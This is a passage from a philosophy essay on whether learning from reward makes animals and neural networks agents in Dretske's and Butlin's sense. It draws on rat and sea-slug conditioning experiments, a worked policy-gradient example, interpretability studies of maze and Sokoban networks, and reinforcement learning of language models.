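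Reward can change even a reflex similar to the knee jerk. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* describes experiments on rats' H-reflex, in which an electrical pulse to a nerve in the leg makes a calf muscle contract through a pathway in the spinal cord. For 50 days, some rats received food whenever this contraction was larger than a set value, and others whenever it was smaller. In 75–80% of the rats, the reflex changed by at least a fifth in the rewarded direction.

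These rats' reflexes are their present size because of the food they brought, which isn't true of the patient's kick. If learning from consequences is enough for action, the kick and the press differ only because nobody has rewarded the patient for kicking. Dretske can resist this conclusion because the food depended on the size of the contraction, and nothing in the training selected one inner state over others for what it indicated. So reward can change how a muscle responds to a stimulus without recruiting an inner state in his sense.

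### Reward for a spontaneous bite

The slug's withdrawal also differs from the rat's press in that it came from classical conditioning. The shock arrived whatever the slug did, so the slug learned about a signal and not about the results of its own movement. The rat's press came from operant conditioning, in which the reinforcer depends on what the animal does. Lockery and Stich thought the difference didn't matter here, because in both cases the state that gains influence is the one that indicates the condition on which reinforcement depends. They expected operant conditioning to follow similar principles at the cellular level, though biologists knew little about this in 1989.

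Researchers have since studied operant conditioning in *Aplysia* by rewarding it for feeding movements. The slug grasps food with a tongue-like organ called the radula, which it pushes out and pulls back. It makes more feeding movements if seaweed follows each one, but not if it gets the same amount of seaweed at unrelated times (Costa, Baxter and Byrne 2022, *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*). The nerve cells that control feeding still produce the same patterns of activity after removal from the animal, and researchers can train these patterns too, by stimulating a nerve that normally responds to food.

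According to Nargeot and Simmers (2012), in *Functional Organization and Adaptability of a Decision-Making Network in Aplysia*, classical and operant conditioning change partly different parts of the slug's feeding network. When food regularly follows a touch on the lips, the pathway from the touch to the feeding neurons becomes stronger, much as in the withdrawal reflex. When food follows the slug's own spontaneous movements, the neurons that start and select those movements change instead. Before operant training, three types of neuron that start each cycle fire irregularly and in no fixed order. Afterwards they fire rhythmically and almost together, and for several hours the slug feeds in a regular rhythm.

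Dretske's account does not explain a change like this, because these experiments contain no F for a recruited state to represent. The slug learned from the consequences of what it did, and food followed every feeding movement, not just those made when a light was on or something touched the lips. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the reward was the only stimulus, so no state could have gained control by indicating anything else.

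Different slug experiments provide good evidence for selection by what a state indicates and for learning from consequences. The rat's training combines the two, because pressing brings food only in the light. An experimenter could combine them in the slug by rewarding feeding movements only while something touched the lips. In a very small artificial network, one can work out the result of such training exactly.

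### The same selectivity in a learning rule

Suppose that a light is on half the time and a program either presses or doesn't. Pressing earns +1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off, and not pressing earns 0. The program has two inner units. Unit c1 is active (equal to 1) exactly when the light is on, and c2 is active at random half the time. The probability of pressing is

p = σ(w1c1 + w2c2 + b)

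The weights w1 and w2 determine how much each unit affects pressing, b is a general tendency to press, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. All three parameters start at 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the program at first presses half the time, regardless of the light.

A policy-gradient rule makes outputs more probable if reward followed them. Unlike Q-learning, it adjusts the probabilities directly and needs no estimates of future reward. In its simplest form, it changes each weight after each trial by

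ηR(a − p)ci

Here η is the learning rate, R is the reward, and a is 1 if the program pressed and 0 if it didn't. There are four equally likely kinds of trial:

| Light | Output | R | a − p | R(a − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | press | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | no press | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| off | press | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| off | no press | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Unit c1 is active only when the light is on, so the expected change in w1 is ¼ × 0.5 × η, or 0.125η. Unit c2 is active equally often on rewarded and punished presses, so the changes to w2 cancel out and the expected change is 0. If c1 were instead active only in the dark, the expected change in w1 would be −0.125η, and c1 would start to prevent presses instead of causing them.

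This is a very clear case of Dretske's "because". c1 differs between the two versions only in what it correlates with, and that alone determines whether it comes to promote pressing or prevent it. The learning rule also works with imperfect correlations, without the certainty that Dretske's strict definition of indication requires. If a unit is active on a fraction q of the trials with the light on and a fraction r of those with it off, the expected first change in its weight is 0.125η(q − r). For a unit that matches the light on nine trials out of ten, this is 0.1η.

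The rule also responds to consequences, as Butlin and Räz require. Suppose the program received +1 whenever the light was on, whether or not it pressed. Trials with a press would raise w1 by as much as trials without one lowered it, so the expected change would be 0. On average, the rule learns only from rewards that depend on the output, unlike a slug, which learns from a shock that it can do nothing about.

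The selection is imperfect, because c2 gains a little influence although it indicates nothing. Once w1 has reached 1, with the other parameters still at 0, the program presses 73% of the time in the light and 50% of the time in the dark. Mistakes in the dark now outweigh successes in the light, and they count against every active unit, including c2. The expected change in c2's weight is about −0.013η, compared with 0.098η for c1's. Further training has to compensate for c2's influence.

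Suppose a tone always accompanies the light. A unit that is active for the tone would get the same update as c1. The calculation shows that learning selects units by what they correlate with, but if two conditions always occur together, we can't use it to determine which of them a unit represents. This is the same problem as with the monarchs and viceroys.

The example also assumes that c1 exists and tracks the light from the start, as C does in Dretske's rat. A deep network usually starts with random connections, and training changes those leading into a unit as well as those leading out. A unit that correlates slightly with the light may gain a little control over pressing, and training may then improve the correlation because the unit has this control. Indication and control would increase together, each helping to explain the other. Dretske could probably accept this, since some correlation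 still has to come first, but the process is messier than connecting an existing indicator.

### States that steer trained networks

To find out whether larger networks contain such states, researchers look for activity that correlates with something and then interfere with that activity. They need the second step because a state can correlate with something without affecting behavior, as the rat's C did before training. Biologists run similar tests. In *Interneuronal mechanisms for learning-induced switch in a sensory response*, pond snails learned not to feed in response to sugar. One neuron in the trained snails responded strongly to the sugar, and when the researchers inactivated it with light, the sugar no longer suppressed feeding.

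An early example in a network trained by reward is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the 2023 study of a network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be. About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 channels, each of which is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. The researchers found 11 channels in which high activity marked the position of the cheese. They tested these channels in two ways:

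- They replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.
- They set a single value, out of 32,768, to a high number at a chosen position in one channel. The network often headed for the corresponding place in the maze, although it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner.

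The second result looks very much like an artificially produced false belief, analogous to the one produced by shining a flashlight into the rat's box. A state that normally marks the cheese occurs without it, and the network goes to the wrong place.

The experiments establish that these channels track the cheese and influence the network's moves. But the researchers studied a finished network, so the experiments don't directly establish that training gave the channels this influence because they track the cheese. That explanation is very plausible, since reaching the cheese earned the reward, but testing it requires changing the training. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in a few levels and produced networks that went after coins.

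In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers didn't give the network a model of the game or a method for planning, but they suspected that it had learned to represent, for each square of the board, the direction from which the character would next step onto the square and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it.

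The researchers tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activity. Each probe took only the 32 numbers that the network stored for one square and classified the square as "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have computed much of the answer. Across the whole board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the character wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

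They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for a suitable direction to a square on the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The percentages show how often the network then solved the level by the long route:

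| Layer of the network | Long walk: probe pattern | Long walk: random pattern | Long push: probe pattern | Long push: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked more often than one might expect, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network less likely to take it. But the difference is large, and hard to explain unless the network uses these states to select its route. Bush and colleagues also tested the network at many points during training and found that the better the probes could decode its plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when given time to wait first.

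The rat's C indicated the light before it affected the paw. But a network state that stands for "the box will next go right from here" correlates with the box going right partly because it makes the network push the box that way, so it is more like an intention than a belief. It couldn't have had that correlation in full before it controlled the pushing, so the correlation can't be why learning gave it control, at least not in the order Dretske describes.

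One answer is that the state also indicates something that doesn't depend on what the network does, such as that a push to the right leads toward a free target. Training could have recruited the state because it indicates this. The network tends to drop blocked routes, which suggests that its plans are sensitive to such facts. But Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict what the network would do, not which pushes would be good, so their results don't settle which of the two descriptions is better.

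### Whether there is a single C to recruit

Dretske writes as if each belief were one state with one connection to a movement, but trained networks are rarely organized that way. The maze network marked the cheese in 11 channels. On a scale of 0 to 1 for how reliably the network went straight to a chosen square, changing one channel scored 0.647 and changing all 11 scored 0.695. Putting the cheese there scored higher still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. In the Sokoban network, each direction corresponded to a pattern across 32 numbers rather than to a single number, and the probes could read it in all three layers.

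The small pressing program shows why this needn't be a problem. Suppose 25 unreliable units replace c1, each active on 60% of trials with the light on and 40% of trials with it off, independently of the others. The expected first change in each unit's weight is only 0.025η, but together the new weights make the light affect pressing as much, on average, as the single perfect unit did. No single unit is a good guide to the light, but whether more than half are active matches the light about 85% of the time. It seems natural to say that C is the pattern of activity across the units, and Butlin's three conditions don't require C to be a single cell or number.

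One could object that the rule never responds to the pattern. It adjusts each weight according to what that one unit does, so it recruits 25 weak correlations, and the pattern's stronger correlation with the light is only a by-product. This objection is fair for this program, but it doesn't apply to every case. Suppose the light is on exactly when two units are both active or both inactive. Neither unit by itself correlates with the light, so the rule's expected first change to each unit's weight would be 0. A network could learn to use the two units only by forming a further unit that responds to their combination, and training would then recruit that unit because of what the combination indicates.

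Redundancy creates a different difficulty. If 11 or more channels track the cheese, the system would probably have learned the behavior even if a single one of them had not tracked it, because the others would have been enough. Each channel can still be among the causes, so asking whether the system would have learned the behavior if C had not indicated F is an unreliable test of whether C was recruited for indicating F. The case of Birch's stranded traveler showed the same weakness.

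Dretske's account has more difficulty if the parts do different jobs. The 11 channels influenced some of the maze network's moves even when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. If a channel helps to represent both the cheese and, say, a nearby wall, training shaped its connections for both reasons. We can still ask what a pattern across many channels was recruited to indicate, but we may have to choose the pattern first, and different ways of dividing up the network's activity could give different answers. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance, and the interventions show that this was a good choice but don't rule out other good ones.

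Learning is similarly spread out in *Aplysia*, despite its small number of neurons. *Computational model of the distributed representation of operant reward memory* (Costa, 2020) reports that after operant training of feeding, four types of neuron become easier to excite and two electrical connections between them become stronger. *Specific plasticity loci and their synergism mediate operant conditioning* (Momohara, Neveu and colleagues, 2021) reports that training also weakens one neuron's inhibition of a cell that helps select feeding movements, but not its effect on another cell. Costa and colleagues recorded from about 100 neurons at a time and found no clear change in how much the neurons fired overall, but the group that pulls the radula back became active earlier in each movement. The researchers think training affected this group because its activity came closest in time to the reward.

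These changes interact rather than simply adding up as the weights of the 25 units do. Baxter, Byrne and Costa simulated the feeding circuit and made the changes separately and in combination. When they made only the neuron B65 easier to excite, feeding patterns became less frequent and less regular, the opposite of what training does. When they also changed two other types of neuron, the patterns became more frequent and more regular. Studying B65 alone therefore doesn't show what its change contributes. If learning gives anything a function here, it gives it to the whole group of neurons, and a recruited C in such a circuit would also have to be a state of the group.

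## Frozen, copied and language-trained networks

A rat can go on learning all its life, but engineers often stop training a network once it performs well and then deploy it. They can also copy it onto other machines or train a second network to imitate it. Unlike a rat, then, a network that has learned a behavior may be unable to learn more, and this helps to show which part of the history matters.

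### After training stops

Suppose a warehouse robot learned to stack boxes through reward, and the engineers then fixed its weights. It stacks as well as before, but nothing that happens to it now will change how it stacks. Does its stacking still count as action?

Butlin describes two ways to decide whether a robot that learned to lift boxes is still an agent after engineers fix its weights. The first defines agents as things that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value. By this definition, the robot stopped being an agent at that point, but it was already one before its first training session, when it moved its arm at random. The second depends on what causes each output. The robot still lifts boxes as it does because of a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value, so on this view it still acts.

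Butlin sees some attraction in the first approach but prefers the second. Agents are interesting because they perform actions, and a theory of agency needs an account of action anyway, since some outputs of agents aren't actions. The second approach also lets an output's history set the standard by which it succeeds or fails.

It also gives more natural verdicts. A pianist whose brain injury leaves her unable to learn anything new is surely still doing something when she plays a sonata she learned years ago. In Dretske's terms, the structuring cause of her playing is that earlier learning, which took place before the injury.

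On the second approach, a system becomes an agent gradually. Partway through its training, for example, the small pressing program pressed in the light 73% of the time, up from 50%. So about 23 of every 73 presses in the light, just under a third, wouldn't have happened without training. If the engineers froze the program at that point, nothing would distinguish these presses from the others, and it would be a mistake to expect a definite answer about any one press.

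Kasirzadeh and McGeer offer a better reason to care about continued learning. They follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in separating habits, in which each performance repeats the last, from skills, in which earlier performances change later ones because, as Ryle puts it, "The agent is still learning." For example, a skilled driver who rents a car abroad soon adjusts to driving on the other side of the road. Trained networks keep their abilities without practice, while human abilities fade. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suspect that the constant adjustment that causes this fading also makes human abilities adaptable.

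By Ryle's standard, a frozen network has only habits, however complicated they are. That is a fair description of the network that kept running past the coin. The network may still be acting, though, since people who eat stale popcorn out of habit are still doing something.

### Copies and mimics

Suppose the engineers now load the robot's weights onto a second robot, which has never been trained. Such copying is common, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer count it as an advantage that networks have over people. But it poses a problem for an account based on history. Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations, not abstract algorithms, and he requires the system itself to have undergone learning. On a strict reading, the first robot is an agent and the second is not, even though both stack boxes in the same way.

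When a second robot runs weights copied from a first, the obvious repair to Dretske's account is to count the first robot's learning as part of the second's history. The second robot lifts boxes as it does because lifting them that way earned reward for the first. Its weights come from that learning, whereas Swampman resembles a person only by coincidence. Dretske might object that the second robot inherited its wiring, as a turtle does. But the copied weights, unlike the turtle's genes, changed during one individual's life because of what its inner states indicated.

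Imitation is a harder case. Engineers who know what a reward-trained system does in each state can use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. In one example, the reward-trained system learned to produce a2 in state s1 because a2 led to s2, where a4 earned a reward of 10. The second network is given s1 with the label a2, and s2 with the label a4. After enough training, it produces the same outputs as the first system.

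Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent. It learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and in a sense it produces a2 for its instrumental value, since that value explains why the original system produces a2. But the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to that value. If the environment changed during the mimic's training so that a2 no longer led to s2, a system learning from reward would eventually drop a2, while the mimic would go on learning it for as long as the labels stayed the same.

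Many people will object that if two networks respond in the same way to every input, either both are agents or neither is. The networks win and lose the same games, and an observer could not tell which one was the agent. One can reply that they may still differ internally, or in how they would respond to further training. But if they match in these respects too, only their histories differ, and Butlin accepts that history alone can determine whether something is an agent, as he thinks it does for the Swampman.

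A better argument for treating the copy and the mimic differently is that different standards shaped their weights. Reward shaped the copy's weights, and agreement with the original system shaped the mimic's. Suppose the original makes a bad move in one rare situation. If the copy and the mimic both make that move, the copy fails by its standard while the mimic succeeds by its own, so the two are supposed to do different things in that situation. Someone who thinks a network can inherit the original's history through copied weights therefore has a reason to deny that it can do so through labels.

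The case matters in practice because engineers now often make small models by distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists distillation attempts among the things that Fable 5's new safeguards detect. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that students can acquire patterns of reasoning that they lacked. If Butlin is right, a company could train an agent by reward and then distill it into a cheaper model that does much the same work without being an agent.

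Many networks, though, are trained with both imitation and reward. The coding model DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues also tested, is a distilled model that its developers trained further with reward. That later training may have preserved some imitated outputs because they led to success. Rupert's point that reinforcement can maintain an innate link it didn't create applies here too, so an output that began as imitation could become an action.

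### Predicting the next word

A large language model is first trained to imitate human writing. In this stage, the longest, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its weights according to the token that came next. Butlin classes this with supervised learning because the feedback supplies the correct output and because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. If the text is "She put the kettle on and made some tea" and the model predicts "toast" instead of "tea", the next input still contains "tea".

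When the model is used, by contrast, each word it produces joins the input for the next one. Choosing a word for the sake of later words might therefore be useful, but the model never learned to do so from the results. A crime novelist mentions an unlocked window in the first chapter so that a thief can climb through it in the ninth. A model trained on crime novels may also mention windows early, but it does so because novelists do. Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent, and his reason applies here too, with human authors in place of the reward-trained system.

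Some translation programs look ahead by comparing several possible sentences before producing one, and a language model might learn to do something similar internally. For example, it could predict the first words of a line of verse better if it had already worked out which rhyme was coming. Butlin says that this still would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word. Someone who thinks that a system's present organization matters could reasonably disagree, since the model would have some of the mechanisms of planning.

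Butlin thinks prediction is a useful ingredient of agency. He imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its replies accordingly, it would be capable of instrumental action.

Philosophers who agree that training matters can still classify language models differently. Kasirzadeh and McGeer list generating human-like text among the achievements of advanced reinforcement learners, citing a 2019 paper on the language model GPT-2. But GPT-2 learned by predicting text, not by reinforcement, so by Butlin's test it belongs with AlexNet.

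### Reward for a whole answer

Developers usually follow this first stage with further training, much of which uses reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two main approaches. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In the other, a program checks whether a math answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. According to the guide, this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now dominates the training of reasoning models and of systems that carry out tasks.

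A model described as "trained on human preferences" may not have learned from reward. DPO, a popular method, turns people's comparisons directly into a supervised training signal. In its usual form, the model learns from answers collected beforehand, and its own outputs during training have no consequences.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Yue and colleagues define it, the model receives a prompt x and produces a sequence of tokens y1, y2, …, yT. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training raises the expected reward.

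This looks like a bandit problem if we treat the whole answer as one output. The model produces an answer, receives a reward and moves on to a prompt that doesn't depend on what it did. If we treat each token as an output, it looks more like a maze, because every token changes the input for the next and reward comes only at the end.

A small calculation shows that training can take account of what the early tokens lead to. Suppose that a model writes out an intermediate step half the time, and otherwise answers at once. It is right 80% of the time with the step and 20% of the time without it. Under the policy-gradient rule from the pressing program, the expected first change in its tendency to write the step is

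η(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.15η

If the model were right equally often whether or not it wrote the step, the two terms would cancel and the change would be 0. The checker does not evaluate the step, so the model learns to write it only because of what follows.

Butlin's remarks give some support to both readings. He treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which suggests the bandit reading. But he also says that a system can't produce words for the sake of later words unless its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate sequences. Reward for a whole answer meets both requirements. The model also computes one token at a time, using the earlier ones as input, which fits the second reading.

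This kind of training probably passes the test, but only just, because until the answer is finished, the only effects the model can learn to exploit are those on its own later computation. Similarly, when you do long multiplication on paper, you write down the carried digit because you will need it later, and the paper only stores it.

### Reward over many steps

The case is clearer when a model uses tools, because something outside the model responds to what it does. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" A model with a search tool has to find out who directed the film before it can search for the director. The first search is useful because it gives the model the director's name as new input. If reward for the final answer strengthens the tendency to make that search,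 the model has learned a means to an end, much as a system does when it learns a route through a maze.

Research groups now train models in this way, but the leading laboratories describe their training only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits reinforcement learning along with other work and lists computer use and browsing among the model's strengths. Neither document says whether rewards covered whole runs of tool use. Anthropic describes pretraining followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but doesn't name the methods. Models this good at long tasks probably received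 reward over many steps, but the evidence about what such training does comes from smaller models.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models completed more tasks when they had enough steps. To test whether their individual moves had also improved, the researchers put both versions of a model in the same situations and scored their next moves. In a grid game called FrozenLake, the score was how well the game could go after a move if all later play were perfect. In a coding task, it was the share of tests that the code passed.

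Training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. The trained model made the better move in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in the coding task, but in 65.7% and 67.3% when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the move. Starting from such mistakes, it went on to succeed in 51.3% of games, compared with 38.6% for the original model.

This fits Butlin's idea of learning over whole episodes, but it complicates the claim that each output is a well-chosen means. The score in the game assumes perfect play afterwards, whereas reward depends on what the model itself does later. A slightly worse move may barely reduce reward if the model is good at recovering from bad positions. So we can say that reward shaped how the model works through a task without assuming that it improved every step.

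### Old abilities and new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward only makes a model do more often what it could already do. If so, reward may seem to explain less about the model's behavior than the earlier training on text does.

Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better than the models they started from with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many. On one set of math problems, a large original model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller test of 30 problems, with the reward-trained model ahead at 16 attempts and behind at 64. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward makes models better at finding reasoning they could already produce.

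Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied this by controlling which methods a model was shown. They trained a small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways. Working forward suits puzzles that ask for the result of a series of operations, and working backward suits puzzles that ask for the starting number. A model that had been shown both methods at first used one or the other at random, and got about 80% of short puzzles right. Reward on longer puzzles then raised its accuracy to at least 95%, mostly by training it to use the right method for each kind of puzzle. Models that had been shown only one method leveled off at about 60% or 50%, and none developed the other method.

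This is close to what Dretske calls recruitment. Before the reward training, the model could use both methods and presumably had inner states that distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, just as the rat could see the light and move its paw before its training. But the model's inner states didn't control which method it used. Reward connected those states to the methods because working backward succeeded on one kind of puzzle and working forward on the other.

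Reward can be a structuring cause even if it creates no new abilities, because it still explains why the model works backward on this puzzle rather than forward. We have to mention the examples the model imitated to explain why it can work backward at all. If reward does build new abilities, it helps explain both why the model can work backward and why it does so here.

Evidence about the weights may seem to give reward a smaller role. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning (broadly defined to include DPO). Only about 5–30% of the weights had changed, whereas supervised training usually changed most of them. When the researchers repeated the training but let only those weights change, they got nearly the same model.

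Later work qualifies this result. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the usual 16-bit number format rounds away many small changes, and that the training signal isn't confined to a few weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allowed for this format and still found a large difference, with 36–92% of weights unchanged after reward training, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised training. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), more weights change as reward training continues. Mukherjee and colleagues think the changes are small mainly because the models trained on outputs close to those they already produced. Supervised training on such outputs also changed few weights.

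The number of weights changed by training is a poor guide to what the training explains. If your friend moves one wire from the furnace to the garage door, most of the house stays the same, but that change explains why the door opens when the room warms up.

Other studies find that training by reward can produce new abilities by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reward to train models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had practiced with, and wrote expressions with structures they hadn't met in training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that practice on simple parts can produce complex reasoning that the original model lacked. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, reward strengthened separate math skills, but the gains didn't reliably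 carry over to problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. The outcome may depend on what a model practices. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

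Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of a model by reward and another by imitation, using the same 200 problems. They then gave both copies and the original model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions like the one about the film director. The original solved 77 at least once, the reward-trained model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. The reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model never did, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. This suggests that real imitators often end up with different dispositions from reward-trained models. The numbers are small, though, and the experiment doesn't test Butlin's perfect mimic, because the imitated examples came from the dataset's annotations rather than from a reward-trained model.

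The two sides may be describing the same change at different scales. Zhu and colleagues found that the original model assigned the trained model's individual moves nearly as high a probability as its own. But the original would hardly ever have produced the trained model's successful runs in full, which were far more probable under the trained model. For such a run, reward explains why the model produces the sequence at all, while training on text still explains where the steps came from.

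### Learning within a conversation

A frozen language model can still appear to learn. Suppose you invent two words and ask a model to reply "left" or "right" to each. It guesses, you tell it whether it was correct, and after a few rounds it answers correctly every time. Has it learned in Dretske's sense, even though none of its weights have changed?

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) analyzes the examples in a prompt as data for a learning rule that the model carries out. On this view, fixed weights don't rule out learning, just as a rat can learn although the rule by which its synapses change stays the same. The record of the conversation changes, and the model uses that record whenever it produces a word.

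Dretske's distinction fits this quite well. The first word now triggers "left" because of the facts your corrections put into the record. If you had corrected the model the other way round, the word would trigger "right". The learning also depends on which reply went with which word, much as the rat's learning depended on the food going with the light.

One can object that the record is just part of the input. On this view, the corrections and the new word trigger the reply together, and the only structuring cause is the training that fixed the weights. Räz would probably agree, since he denies that a program acts if its designers fixed its response to every possible history. As with the bandit program's record of payouts, the answer depends on whether we count the record as part of the system. Including it seems reasonable, because it lasts from one reply to the next and determines what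 each new word will trigger. The lesson disappears when the conversation ends, but a rat that forgot everything overnight would still have learned something during the day.

Even if this is learning, it may not be enough for Butlin, who requires a process that functions to bring about a certain kind of feedback. A model trained only on text may respond to correction simply because people in the text do. Rewarding a model over many steps could give the process this function, since the model can then get more reward by using the results of its earlier attempts. The improved recovery that Zhu and colleagues observed may be an example. If so, a network whose weights no longer change could still learn from consequences within a single task.

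Kasirzadeh and McGeer hold that a system is responsible for its behavior, in a basic sense, if it understands what makes a performance good or bad, can use correction to improve and can explain what it did. They leave open whether trained networks can meet this standard, and suspect that meeting it is a matter of degree. The standard concerns what a system can do now, so a distilled model might meet it as well as its teacher does. Someone who followed Butlin would still have to say that only the teacher acts.
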